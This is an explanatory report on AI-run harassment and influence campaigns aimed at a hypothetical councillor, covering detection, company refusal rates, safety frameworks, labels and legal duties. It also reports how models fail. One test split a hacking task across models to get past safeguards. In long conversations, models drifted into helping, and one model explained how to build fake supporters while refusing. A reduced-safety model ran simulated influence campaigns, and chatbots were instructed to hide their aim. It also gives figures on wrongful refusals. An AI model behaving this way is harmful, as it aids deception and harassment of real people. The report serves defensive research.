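Some people also write in a formulaic way about everything. Suppose such people run 5% of accounts, and the detector marks their posts as often as those from AI-run accounts. Looking for accounts with twenty marked posts would then rule out nearly all the ordinary users, but not the formulaic writers.

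| Evidence about the account | Probability that it is AI-run |
|---|---|
| One marked post | 1.5% |
| Ten independent marked posts | 37% |
| Twenty independent marked posts | 97% |
| Twenty marked posts worth only five independent ones | 7% |
| Twenty independent marked posts, with 5 formulaic writers per 100 accounts | 17% |

More posts would hardly help in the last case, because the detector can't distinguish the one AI-run account from the five formulaic people. The probability can never rise above one in six. This is a good reason to follow Trokhymovych and colleagues' advice not to use their detectors for automatic bans and to have a person review any punishment.

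Pooling evidence by account also wouldn't help the councillor if each of the three hundred accounts sent her one message and then stopped posting. An investigator would have to pool it across accounts instead.

### What accounts still share when every post is new

Varied wording defeats searches for copied text, and bot detectors can also be less accurate on AI-run accounts. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a test in which detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy on a simulated network of such accounts.

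The most durable signals come from the campaign's goal. An operator who wants traffic for a website has to post links to it, however varied the text around them. All the fox8 accounts linked to at least one of the three sites, but Yang and Menczer had selected them for this, so the links can't independently confirm that the accounts belonged together. The accounts' replies to one another are independent evidence. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of other users who had posted the same ChatGPT phrase, and who therefore probably shared an interest in AI.

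Other signals come from operators' shortcuts and disappear if operators take more care. The fox8 bots each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas real follower counts differ widely. An operator could easily vary the number. Simultaneous bursts of posts are another common clue, but *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts now adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses traces such as leaked instructions and repeated passages to reconstruct how one AI-driven campaign produced its text. Yang and Menczer expected operators to learn to filter out such slips.

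Creation dates can expose a group of accounts opened in the same week. They would not have exposed the fox8 botnet, because most of its accounts were more than seven years old. But old accounts may change owners, so a sudden shift in an account's habits could be more revealing than its age.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns that faked grassroots support and found remarkably similar patterns of coordination in all of them. It offers two explanations. Paid workers don't believe in the cause, so they put little effort into making each false identity distinct. And any campaign has to coordinate its messages. The first explanation is weaker for AI agents, because they don't need motivation to invent distinct personalities, but the second still applies. In the simulation by researchers at the University of Southern California, AI operators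 mostly re-shared one another's posts even though they wrote new text each time.

Real people also coordinate, or appear to. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities can align people's activity without any deliberate strategy. If the council closes the swimming pool, hundreds of angry parents may write to the same councillor that night, and a fake campaign would have the same timing and target. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether the accounts had mentioned the town before and whether several had logged in from one device.

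### Planting a campaign in real posts

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) combined evidence about text with evidence about groups. He had a GPT model write messages and planted them in streams of real social media posts, so he knew which messages were artificial. He then compared several detectors on single messages. The best was based on RoBERTa, a smaller language model that researchers often train as a classifier.

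Next, Grimme pooled the detector's results by user, by period and by topic. One message that looks generated is weak evidence, but an unusually large number on a new topic within a few hours might indicate what he calls a micro-campaign. This method recovered clear patterns in the simulated campaigns.

When applied to posts from the 2024 American presidential election, the method indicated growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

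The planted messages show that pooling can find campaigns of the kind Grimme created. The election result is weaker evidence, because nobody had a list of the real campaigns to check it against. An increase in posts that look generated could come from covert operators or from supporters who had begun using ChatGPT to polish their own posts. Posts by people also become more formulaic during elections, because volunteers repeat slogans and react to the same speech within minutes. Pooling would group those false alarms by time and topic, as it would a campaign's posts.

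Researchers could estimate the number of false alarms by running the same method on posts from the 2016 election, before models could write convincing posts. Any AI campaigns it seemed to find there would be mistakes. A 2024 result well above the 2016 level would be much more persuasive, although it still wouldn't separate covert operators from supporters who used a chatbot.

### Proving that a person holds the account

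Platforms could ask users to prove that they are real instead of inferring it from their posts. An identity check ties an account to a document, such as a passport. A proof of personhood is meant to show only that a distinct human holds the account, ideally without revealing who. Schroeder and colleagues proposed stronger proofs of this kind, among other measures, against AI swarms.

Either method would make three hundred accounts harder to obtain, because one person would need three hundred documents or three hundred helpers. But neither would establish who writes the posts. A verified person can hand the account to an AI agent, rent it to a campaign or lose it to a thief, and the account would still count as verified. Asking people to repeat the check would make renting less convenient, but it would also annoy other users.

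The main effect may be on price. If renting a verified account cost $20 (an invented figure), renting three hundred would cost $6,000. That would probably deter a resident with a grudge against the councillor, but it would matter much less to a campaign with a budget like the $600,000 a year in one of the Russian plans OpenAI described.

Yang and Menczer mention a narrower idea, in which a platform would make an account prove that a post is organic before showing it to many people. This would spare most users, but it is hard to see what would count as proof, since anyone can type out a paragraph that a model wrote. The check also wouldn't stop messages sent directly to the councillor.

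Identity checks can be dangerous for dissidents and for people hiding from stalkers. If a platform keeps a record that connects names to accounts, a government can demand it or a hacker can steal it. The Chinese teams that harassed critics abroad also pressured at least one critic's relatives, so critics who post anonymously may also be protecting their families.

A well-designed proof of personhood could avoid creating a record of who is behind each account, but its users would have to trust whoever issued it. Refugees and others without papers might be unable to get one. Making the check voluntary would help, but people who can't safely verify themselves would still lose some of their audience if a platform showed verified people's posts more widely.

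### What outside researchers can't see

Yang and Menczer found the AI-run network fox8 with a search tool that Twitter provided to researchers. Twitter then ended free access, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or find new AI-run networks.

The effects are visible in later studies. Dawkins and colleagues took their human posts from collections that other researchers had made before X began charging for access. Trokhymovych and colleagues used Reddit posts from 2018 and earlier, exported Telegram chats by hand, and relied on fox8 for their test on real bots. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same detectors would work on the bots now active on X.

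Some researchers have built artificial campaigns instead. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues assembled them from pieces of real campaigns because platforms' rules on sharing data had left the field without enough real examples. *TeleTwin* simulates Telegram discussions during crises. Researchers know which accounts in an artificial campaign are false, but the campaign can include only tactics that they thought of or had already seen.

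Outside researchers can often collect public posts, but text is what language models imitate best. Only the platform can see login addresses, devices and private messages, and it has good reason not to share all of this, because doing so would expose ordinary users too. Researchers therefore see almost no harassment by private message unless the target shares it.

Jackson and Hendrix (2026) mention in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. The number alone doesn't show whether models ran those accounts or how many genuine users lost theirs by mistake. With a list of the accounts and their past posts, researchers could start to find out, and could test a method like Grimme's on real cases.

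## How much abuse do the AI companies prevent?

Nobody knows how much abuse the companies prevent, because they can count the requests their models refuse but not the harm that would have followed. In their tests, recent models decline most openly harmful requests. But a refusal prevents abuse only if the person then gives up. Someone who wants three hundred polite letters to a councillor may get them from another model, or from the same one by not mentioning their purpose.

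### From usage rules to bans

Companies that run large models first write rules for how customers may use them. These rules don't prevent abuse on their own, but they determine which requests the model should refuse and which accounts the company can close. The company then trains the model to recognise and refuse requests that break the rules.

AI companies use other safeguards in addition to training. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also uses classifiers, detection after the fact, and action against the people behind the abuse. These classifiers are separate software that checks requests or replies, so they can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Anthropic's extra safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, focus on areas such as biology and hacking, so preventing harassment probably depends more on the model's own refusals and on human investigators.

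Investigators can look for patterns that don't show up in any single conversation, such as a customer who keeps generating political comments in batches. If they find a covert campaign, the company bans the accounts. Anthropic also uses the findings to strengthen its safeguards and, when it considers this appropriate, shares intelligence with authorities and other companies.

Sharing information matters because an AI company and a social media platform see different parts of the same campaign. Suppose one customer asks a chatbot for three hundred versions of a letter to the councillor. The AI company can see that one person requested them all, but not whether anyone sent them, or from how many accounts. The customer might run a residents' group that wants a different letter for each member. The platform can see three hundred accounts writing to the councillor overnight, where they logged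 in from and whether she blocked them, but not that one person requested all the letters. Together, the two records might show within minutes whether the letters came from a real group or from one person using many accounts.

However, an AI company can only share such evidence if it keeps and examines its customers' conversations, including some in which people describe abuse they have suffered. If one company wrongly suspects a customer, sharing the evidence could also lead other companies to suspect them.

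Banning someone at the first bad request isn't always the best response. ChatGPT refused to help a user with a planned campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Two weeks later the user came back with a status report, and OpenAI used a hashtag in it to find the campaign's posts. If OpenAI had closed the account after the refusal, it might never have found them.

### How often recent models refuse

AI companies publish safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage rules. A separate test on elections used 300 harmful and 300 acceptable requests based on patterns in real use. Anthropic tested the model both as outside developers receive it and in the Claude app, where it has standing instructions for handling sensitive subjects.

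| Test | Model alone | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it did not help with, 16 areas | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Acceptable requests it wrongly refused, 16 areas | 0% | 0.3% |
| Harmful election requests it did not help with | 99.7% | 100% |
| Long election conversations it handled properly throughout | 90% | 88% |

The figures average results across 16 areas, including illegal drugs and violence, so they can't show how the model handles harassment in particular. Anthropic also graded strictly, counting some answers as failures because they contained practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

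The drop seen in long conversations is more relevant to covert campaigns, because an operator can reveal the purpose of the work gradually. Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios about influence operations and had an older Claude model play the user in ten conversations per scenario. In some scenarios, the user wanted profiles of dissidents or a network of invented citizens. Others looked like ordinary office work, such as editing copy or sorting posts. Even partial help towards a harmful result counted as a failure.

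Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 usually withheld the most harmful steps. In one case it helped with the messaging for a social media campaign, but wouldn't produce a coordinated posting schedule or false histories for the accounts. It was less reliable over long conversations, sometimes helping before the user's aim was clear and sometimes agreeing to something it had already refused. In another test, it repeatedly refused to build a list of fake political supporters, but in explaining its refusal it described how someone could build one.

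Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model handled long conversations about influence operations worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, did. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the September figures are one model out of date. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newer model's system card, includes malicious influence campaigns in its contents list.

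AI agents are a harder case because they can carry out abuse as well as write it. In 2024, a benchmark called AgentHarm gave models 110 harmful tasks, some involving harassment, and found leading models surprisingly willing to comply even without a jailbreak. Anthropic now tests models that control a computer on 112 harmful tasks, which cover surveillance, spreading harmful content and abuse at scale. Fable 5.1 refused 86% of them and Opus 5 refused 94%. The two tests use different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much agents have improved since 2024. Anthropic ran its test with its other safeguards switched off. Those safeguards would still have a lot to catch with a model that accepts about one harmful task in seven, as Fable 5.1 did.

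OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some taken from real use and others written by people trying to break its safeguards. OpenAI has also published harassment figures for ChatGPT agent, an older product released in 2025. On difficult examples involving threatening harassment, 80% of its responses were safe, compared with 67% for OpenAI's o3 model. For non-violent hate, the rate was 93%, compared with 84% for o3.

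On OpenAI's standard test, the same agent scored 100% in a combined category that included hate and threatening harassment. The 80% score is lower because OpenAI deliberately chose harder examples for that set, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. So neither figure measures the share of real harassment requests that get through. A company could truthfully report either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

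Google's published assessments provide less information about how much abuse the company prevents. Its risk report for Gemini 3 Pro covers harmful manipulation, but Google DeepMind explains that the report focuses on the capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Measuring capabilities doesn't show how readily a model will help with abuse, since a model with a dangerous ability may nearly always refuse to use it.

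The companies measured all of these rates by testing their own products, and they have a commercial reason to report good results. Anthropic did, however, publish several results that were worse than its earlier models'. Independent researchers also found an improvement when they repeated the *HATEBENCH* test on GPT-4.

### What people do after a refusal

Even an accurate refusal rate would overstate how much abuse a company prevents if some of the people refused get what they want elsewhere. To take invented numbers, suppose 100 people ask a model to help them harass someone, and it refuses 95. If 70 of those 95 use another model or write the material themselves, the refusals have prevented 25 cases of harassment. No company has published how many people give up after a refusal, which is the figure that matters most here.

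The amount of abuse the companies prevent probably depends on who is attempting it. A man who is furious with his former girlfriend late at night may not look for another model if one refuses, and he might feel differently in the morning. A government office has staff who can spend a week finding an alternative. Axios reports that after Anthropic cut off a surveillance operation in Mali, the government ran its platform on its own computers with other models. That case involved surveillance rather than harassment, but writing insults takes much less technical skill than running a surveillance platform.

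An operator can also keep using the model that refused by asking only for the parts that look innocent, such as translating or shortening a paragraph. The polite letters to the councillor are a harder case because each one is acceptable on its own. Only the number of letters and the false names make them abusive, and the person asking need not mention either.

The clearest test of evading safeguards by splitting up a task comes from hacking. Outside testers divided the work between Fable 5.1 and a less capable model, without telling Fable 5.1 the target or overall aim. They produced a working attack in four of ten sessions, although the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. The weaker model supplied the most dangerous part each time, and Anthropic expects that such a model could have done about as well alone.

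Harassment should be easier to split up, because no step requires an advanced model. Even Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model, readily wrote hateful text in the *HATEBENCH* replication. The operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used its most capable class, Fable and Mythos, except in one case where someone was copying a model's abilities. This is consistent with propagandists not needing the best model, though price and recent release dates could also explain it.

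OpenAI has tried to make it harder for users to split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. For GPT-6 Astra, it improved its safeguards' ability to consider a user's other conversations, in work that focused largely on hacking. This could expose someone who spreads the requests across several conversations, but it can't help if the other requests went to a different company.

Refusals can make abuse harder even when they don't stop it. Someone who has to switch models loses time, and may get worse text or need technical help.

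### When a model refuses the wrong person

People who fight abuse need to discuss it in the same words as people who commit it, so a model that refuses whenever it sees abusive language would fail users with legitimate requests. A volunteer may paste a hateful paragraph into a chatbot and ask what it implies. A moderator may need to know what a new slur means, and a novelist may want to write a convincing bigot. Someone who has received two hundred threats may want to give the model all of them to get a summary for the police.

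Recent models seem to refuse acceptable requests rarely. Fable 5.1 wrongly refused none of the acceptable requests in Anthropic's test when tested alone, and 0.34% in the Claude app. Sonnet 5, an earlier and smaller Claude model, wrongly refused 1.5% in the app. In a separate test with 1,350 pairs of political requests, including requests to argue for one side, Fable 5.1 declined 2.1% without the app's instructions, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Some people might think a model should decline a few of those requests, so the 2.1% isn't purely a count of mistakes.

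These averages could hide problems for particular groups. Anthropic chose requests it considered clearly acceptable, but a real volunteer might paste in a vicious post with no explanation. The tests also don't seem designed to count partial refusals. When a user asked for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call about polling places, Fable 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. That is a reasonable compromise, though the novelist might still want the script.

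With Fable 5.1, the app's instructions increased safe responses to harmful requests by 4.86 percentage points, or 486 in every 10,000. They also added 34 wrongful refusals per 10,000 acceptable requests on the same subjects. At these rates, the number of extra wrongful refusals would roughly equal the number of harmful answers prevented if there were about 14 acceptable requests (486 / 34) for each harmful one. In real use there may be far more than 14. But someone who is wrongly refused can usually explain the request and try again, so one wrongful refusal should count for much less than one harmful answer.

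A model can sometimes become safer without becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. A model that can identify why someone is quoting abuse can refuse fewer of the harmless requests that quote it.

### Do the companies' safety frameworks cover persuasion?

The large AI companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if a model has them. The companies disagree about whether persuasion should be one of these abilities.

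OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It reasoned that persuasion did not fit the specific class of severe harms the framework was for, and that its usage rules and misuse investigations could deal with political manipulation. As a result, a very persuasive model would not trigger the framework's safeguards for that reason alone. OpenAI still prohibits covert campaigns and has banned several since then, including the Russian accounts it linked to the International Burke Institute.

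Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved the other way and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It was concerned that someone could misuse models to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. But in March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as exploratory, so its place on the list may overstate how settled it is. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

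Anthropic's framework has two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

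The released version of Fable 5.1 refused to take part in Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, so Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training. This version ran two campaigns, each lasting several simulated weeks, on imitation social networks that banned accounts and limited how fast it could post. One campaign aimed to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other aimed to inflame social divisions. At the hardest setting, the model's median score out of 32 was 29.5 on the voting campaign and 28.5 on the social divisions campaign, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Opus 5.

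Those scores were in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer measure differences near the threshold. The targets were also Claude models, so the test couldn't measure whether real voters would trust the accounts or still believe them a month later. The test is better evidence that a model can handle a campaign's logistics. This makes refusals more important than they were when a model could only write the posts, but an open-weight model with similar abilities would take over much of the work campaign staff still do.

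All these thresholds concern severe harm or campaigns that need advanced abilities. Harassing one councillor involves neither, so a company could follow its framework perfectly without considering her case. Her protection depends on the company's ordinary usage rules and on whether an investigator notices one customer asking for three hundred letters.

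## Do labels, warnings and legal duties protect people?

Labelling a message as AI-written barely changes how much it persuades people, but warning them that a chatbot is, or might be, trying to persuade them roughly halves its effect. The law mostly requires the label rather than the warning, and it rarely sets a deadline for anyone to stop AI-run accounts that are attacking someone.

### A label that mentions only AI

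*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told readers that the writer was an expert AI model, told them it was a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the writer. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and the plausible range excluded a change of more than 2 points in either direction.

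About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they had noticed it. However, calling the model an "expert" may have made it sound more trustworthy than a plain label would have. The researchers also chose policies that few people had firm views on, and readers may respond differently to a machine's arguments about subjects they already care about.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a similar test from July 2026, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a live chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. But 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to AI, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew. In the American experiment, the label made no difference even though it was news to many readers, since only 31% of the people who saw no label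 thought AI had written the message.

Some earlier studies seem to disagree with the results above but are compatible with them, because people can give a message a lower rating and still move towards its position. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

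*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that flatter their users. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated willingness to use it again, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A basic AI label changed neither people's opinion of the chatbot nor its influence on them.

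### What a label can still do

A label should matter more when a reader's judgement depends on who is speaking. The personas used by AI accounts in the undisclosed Reddit experiment included a trauma counsellor. With a label, readers would have known that the commenter had no such experience, even if they still found the argument sound. If a hundred AI-run accounts wrote to the councillor, she would know from labels that she wasn't hearing from a hundred residents. The experiments above each tested one message or one chatbot, so they provide no evidence on how labels change people's responses to a false crowd.

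Labels can also help people decide whether to talk to a machine at all. The British experiment couldn't measure this, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could leave.

Labels could inadvertently help covert operators. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites research in which labels made AI-generated content seem less authentic and the unlabelled content around it seem more authentic. If most people label their generated posts, an operator who doesn't may be easier to believe. The Debrief reports another result, in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

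### Warnings about persuasion

In the British experiment, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They were also more likely to want penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The notice combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which mattered most. Such a notice also requires an operator who is honest about its aim, and the group that secretly opposes the bus lane is hiding its aim.

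A general warning doesn't need the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall measurably.

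Participants read the warning just before a conversation they knew was with AI, so the experiments can't show whether it would still help a month later, or against an AI account posing as a neighbour. Warnings can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. For example, the bias warning tested by DiGiuseppe and Robison made a chatbot less effective at correcting economic misconceptions.

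Another approach, prebunking, teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment on YouTube that showed about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false choices. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a combined analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that this kind of training improves discernment without making people distrust everything.

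Recognising a manipulative tactic doesn't always lead to better judgement. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people, in which training against emotional manipulation helped them identify it. The training helped them tell true claims from false ones only if they also got a reminder to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and videos, so it may not apply to a chatbot that mixes useful answers with manipulative ones.

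Few of these studies measured what people did. Gallegos and colleagues found no effect of labels on whether readers said they intended to share a message, but did not observe any sharing. One of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, about housing policy, asked people to choose which of two charities would receive a $100 donation. They averaged this choice with answers to four opinion questions, so their main result doesn't show whether the warning changed which charity people chose.

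### Tools for the person under attack

Labels and warnings are of little use to someone who already knows the messages are hostile. A tool could instead hide the abuse, summarise it, or help the person respond. The evidence for such tools is weaker than the evidence for warnings, and the closest tests measured something else.

*HateBuffer* (2025) tested hiding the targets of hateful comments to protect content moderators, and used a questionnaire to ask them whether this helped with their work and well-being. Moderators read abuse of strangers, whereas the councillor would know whose name was hidden.

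*SnuggleSense* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for survivors of online harm. The tool takes them through questions about what happened and suggests next steps, drawing on people with similar experiences. In a controlled experiment, it helped people make sense of the harm better than an unstructured process did. The tool does not reduce the number of messages they receive.

A model can also draft replies to harassment. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), three evaluators preferred the AI-written reply in 80.2% of about 100 cases. Their agreement was poor at first and became almost perfect only after four meetings to settle differences, so the figure is closer to a group judgment than to three independent ones. The evaluators were not the targets, and nobody sent the replies to see whether the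 harassment stopped.

Hiding abuse is also risky, because if one of a hundred filtered messages contains a credible threat, the councillor may not learn that she needs the police. A useful tool would have to pick out threats reliably and keep the original messages as evidence. Testing its average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because missing a threat could do far more harm than letting an insult through.

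### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception with AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban applies when a system uses manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The councillor could argue that her case met these conditions if a hundred false residents drove her to resign, but probably not if she ignored them.

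The labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them in detail, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Companies that provide chatbots, social media bots or AI agents must design them to tell people, no later than the first contact, that they are dealing with AI. The guidelines add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for.

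Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the text their systems generate. Amendments published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes a voluntary code that sets out practical ways to meet the marking and labelling duties.

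Organisations that publish generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines expect the responsible party's identity to be public, so a covert agency could not use this exemption without revealing who it is.

An agency that ran a hundred undisclosed bots against the councillor would therefore probably break the rules. But Article 50 leaves gaps that other attackers could fall into:

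- A resident with a grudge who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes has no duty to label its text.
- If that resident copies a chatbot's text into a message, the councillor isn't interacting directly with AI, so the chatbot doesn't have to identify itself to her.
- Private messages don't count as published text.
- A platform that only carries other people's generated text has no duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

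The Digital Services Act fills part of the last gap. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and take steps to reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. In doing so, they must consider fake and automated accounts. All platforms must also let users report illegal content and must handle the reports promptly and carefully.

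The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, separate from the one on labelling. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, among other risks. The code focuses on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so a campaign against one local politician would probably fall outside both the code and the companies' own safety frameworks.

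### A hundred accounts against one person

Suppose a hundred AI-run accounts contact the councillor overnight. Her protection would depend heavily on where she lived.

| Rule | Who must act | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU manipulation ban | Provider or professional user of the AI | Deception, a distorted decision and significant harm | At all times, but with no deadline for ending an attack |
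| EU Article 50 | Provider of the bots, or professional publisher of the text | AI is talking to people, or wrote certain public texts | By first contact |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | A report that explains why the content is illegal | In a "timely" manner |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Companies that sign it | Signs that a model could manipulate on a large scale | No deadline for a single target |
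| UK Online Safety Act | Platform | Reasonable grounds to infer an offence | "Swiftly" once aware |
| China's labelling rules | AI provider, user who posts, and platform | Hidden marks, the user's declaration or traces of AI | When the content appears |
| US stalking and threat laws | Police and prosecutors | Intent to harass and repeated acts, or a genuine threat | No deadline |
| California's bot law | Person who runs the bots | Deception meant to sell something or sway a vote | When the bot communicates |
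| US Take It Down Act | Platform | A valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours |

The Online Safety Act may fit her case best. It covers harassment, stalking and threats, and a platform can act without knowing who runs the accounts. For posts by a bot, the platform considers the intentions of whoever it can assume controls the bot. If it can link the hundred accounts to one controller, it may infer a course of harassment that no single polite message would reveal. Without that link, the messages look like fair questions to a politician from a hundred unrelated people.

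China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further than Article 50 by requiring platforms to look for generated content. Platforms must check files for hidden marks, and if they find none but detect other traces of AI generation, they must label the post as suspected AI content. The label could warn the councillor about the accounts, but they could keep writing to her. Detectors are also unreliable on short posts, so platforms could wrongly label some real residents' posts.

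In the United States, a harassment victim's main protection is criminal law. The federal stalking statute covers repeated online conduct that is intended to harass or intimidate and that causes serious fear or substantial emotional distress. It applies whether a person or a model writes the messages, but police still have to find the person responsible. A separate federal law covers threats. Under Section 230, a 1996 law, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post.

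California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, forbids people to use undisclosed bots to deceive someone in order to make a sale or influence a vote in an election. It would not cover bots that only try to distress the councillor, but it might apply if they urged residents to vote her out.

The Take It Down Act has the clearest deadline, but it covers only intimate images, real or generated. If one of the 100 accounts posted a fake nude picture of the councillor, the platform would have to remove it within two days of a valid request, but the Act would not stop the other 99 from sending text.

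Harassment can harm people within a night, so the speed of enforcement matters. A complaint about a breach of Article 50 could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies. But when national authorities refer a case about a system that only the EU's AI Office supervises, the amendments give the Office up to four months to tell them whether it intends to act.

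### Objections about free speech and privacy

A short deadline for removing text would probably make platforms remove too much. Intimate images are fairly easy to recognise, although critics worry about false removal requests even for those. A platform with 48 hours to judge a hundred polite complaints might delete them all, including genuine ones from parents angry about the swimming pool. American courts are especially protective of criticism of public officials. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that convicting someone for a threat requires proof that they were at least reckless about whether it would be seen as threatening.

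Ofcom suggested bulk muting and limits on posting speed for pile-ons. These measures could answer part of this objection, since genuine critics could still speak and could be heard later.

Labels can harm honest people too. The *LinkedIn* paper cites a 2019 experiment in which suspicion of AI reduced trust in profiles even though people had written all of them. A refugee who uses a model to translate her own posts could lose readers if she had to label them. The EU's exemption for personal use covers her, but it also covers the resident with a grudge. Narrowing the exemption to exclude him could exclude her too, unless the law also considered their intent.

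The guidelines advise that agents disclose whom they act for, which creates a privacy problem. This disclosure would help the councillor find the person behind the accounts, but it could endanger a dissident who used an agent to answer readers. A label that disclosed only that the agent was a machine would be safer for the dissident but less useful to the councillor.

Keeping records is another way to trace an attacker. Under China's rules, a provider can omit the visible label at a user's request if it keeps records about that user for at least six months. Such records, like identity checks, could help police find a stalker, but they could also help a government find its critics. Requiring a court order and deleting the records sooner would reduce the danger to critics, but neither would help much where the courts aren't independent.

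### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy the platform's blue "verified" tick without a meaningful identity check. The tick could make fake accounts look more genuine. The Commission also penalised X for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which they need to find such accounts. In Britain, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, including its assessment of the risk of illegal content.

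Both penalties could help targets indirectly, but neither punished a platform for failing to stop an attack on a particular person. Article 50 has applied for only four months, and the extra time for marking text ran out on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will enforce it. Criminal law has led to a prison sentence in at least one case involving generated text, that of James Florence, but only after years of stalking.
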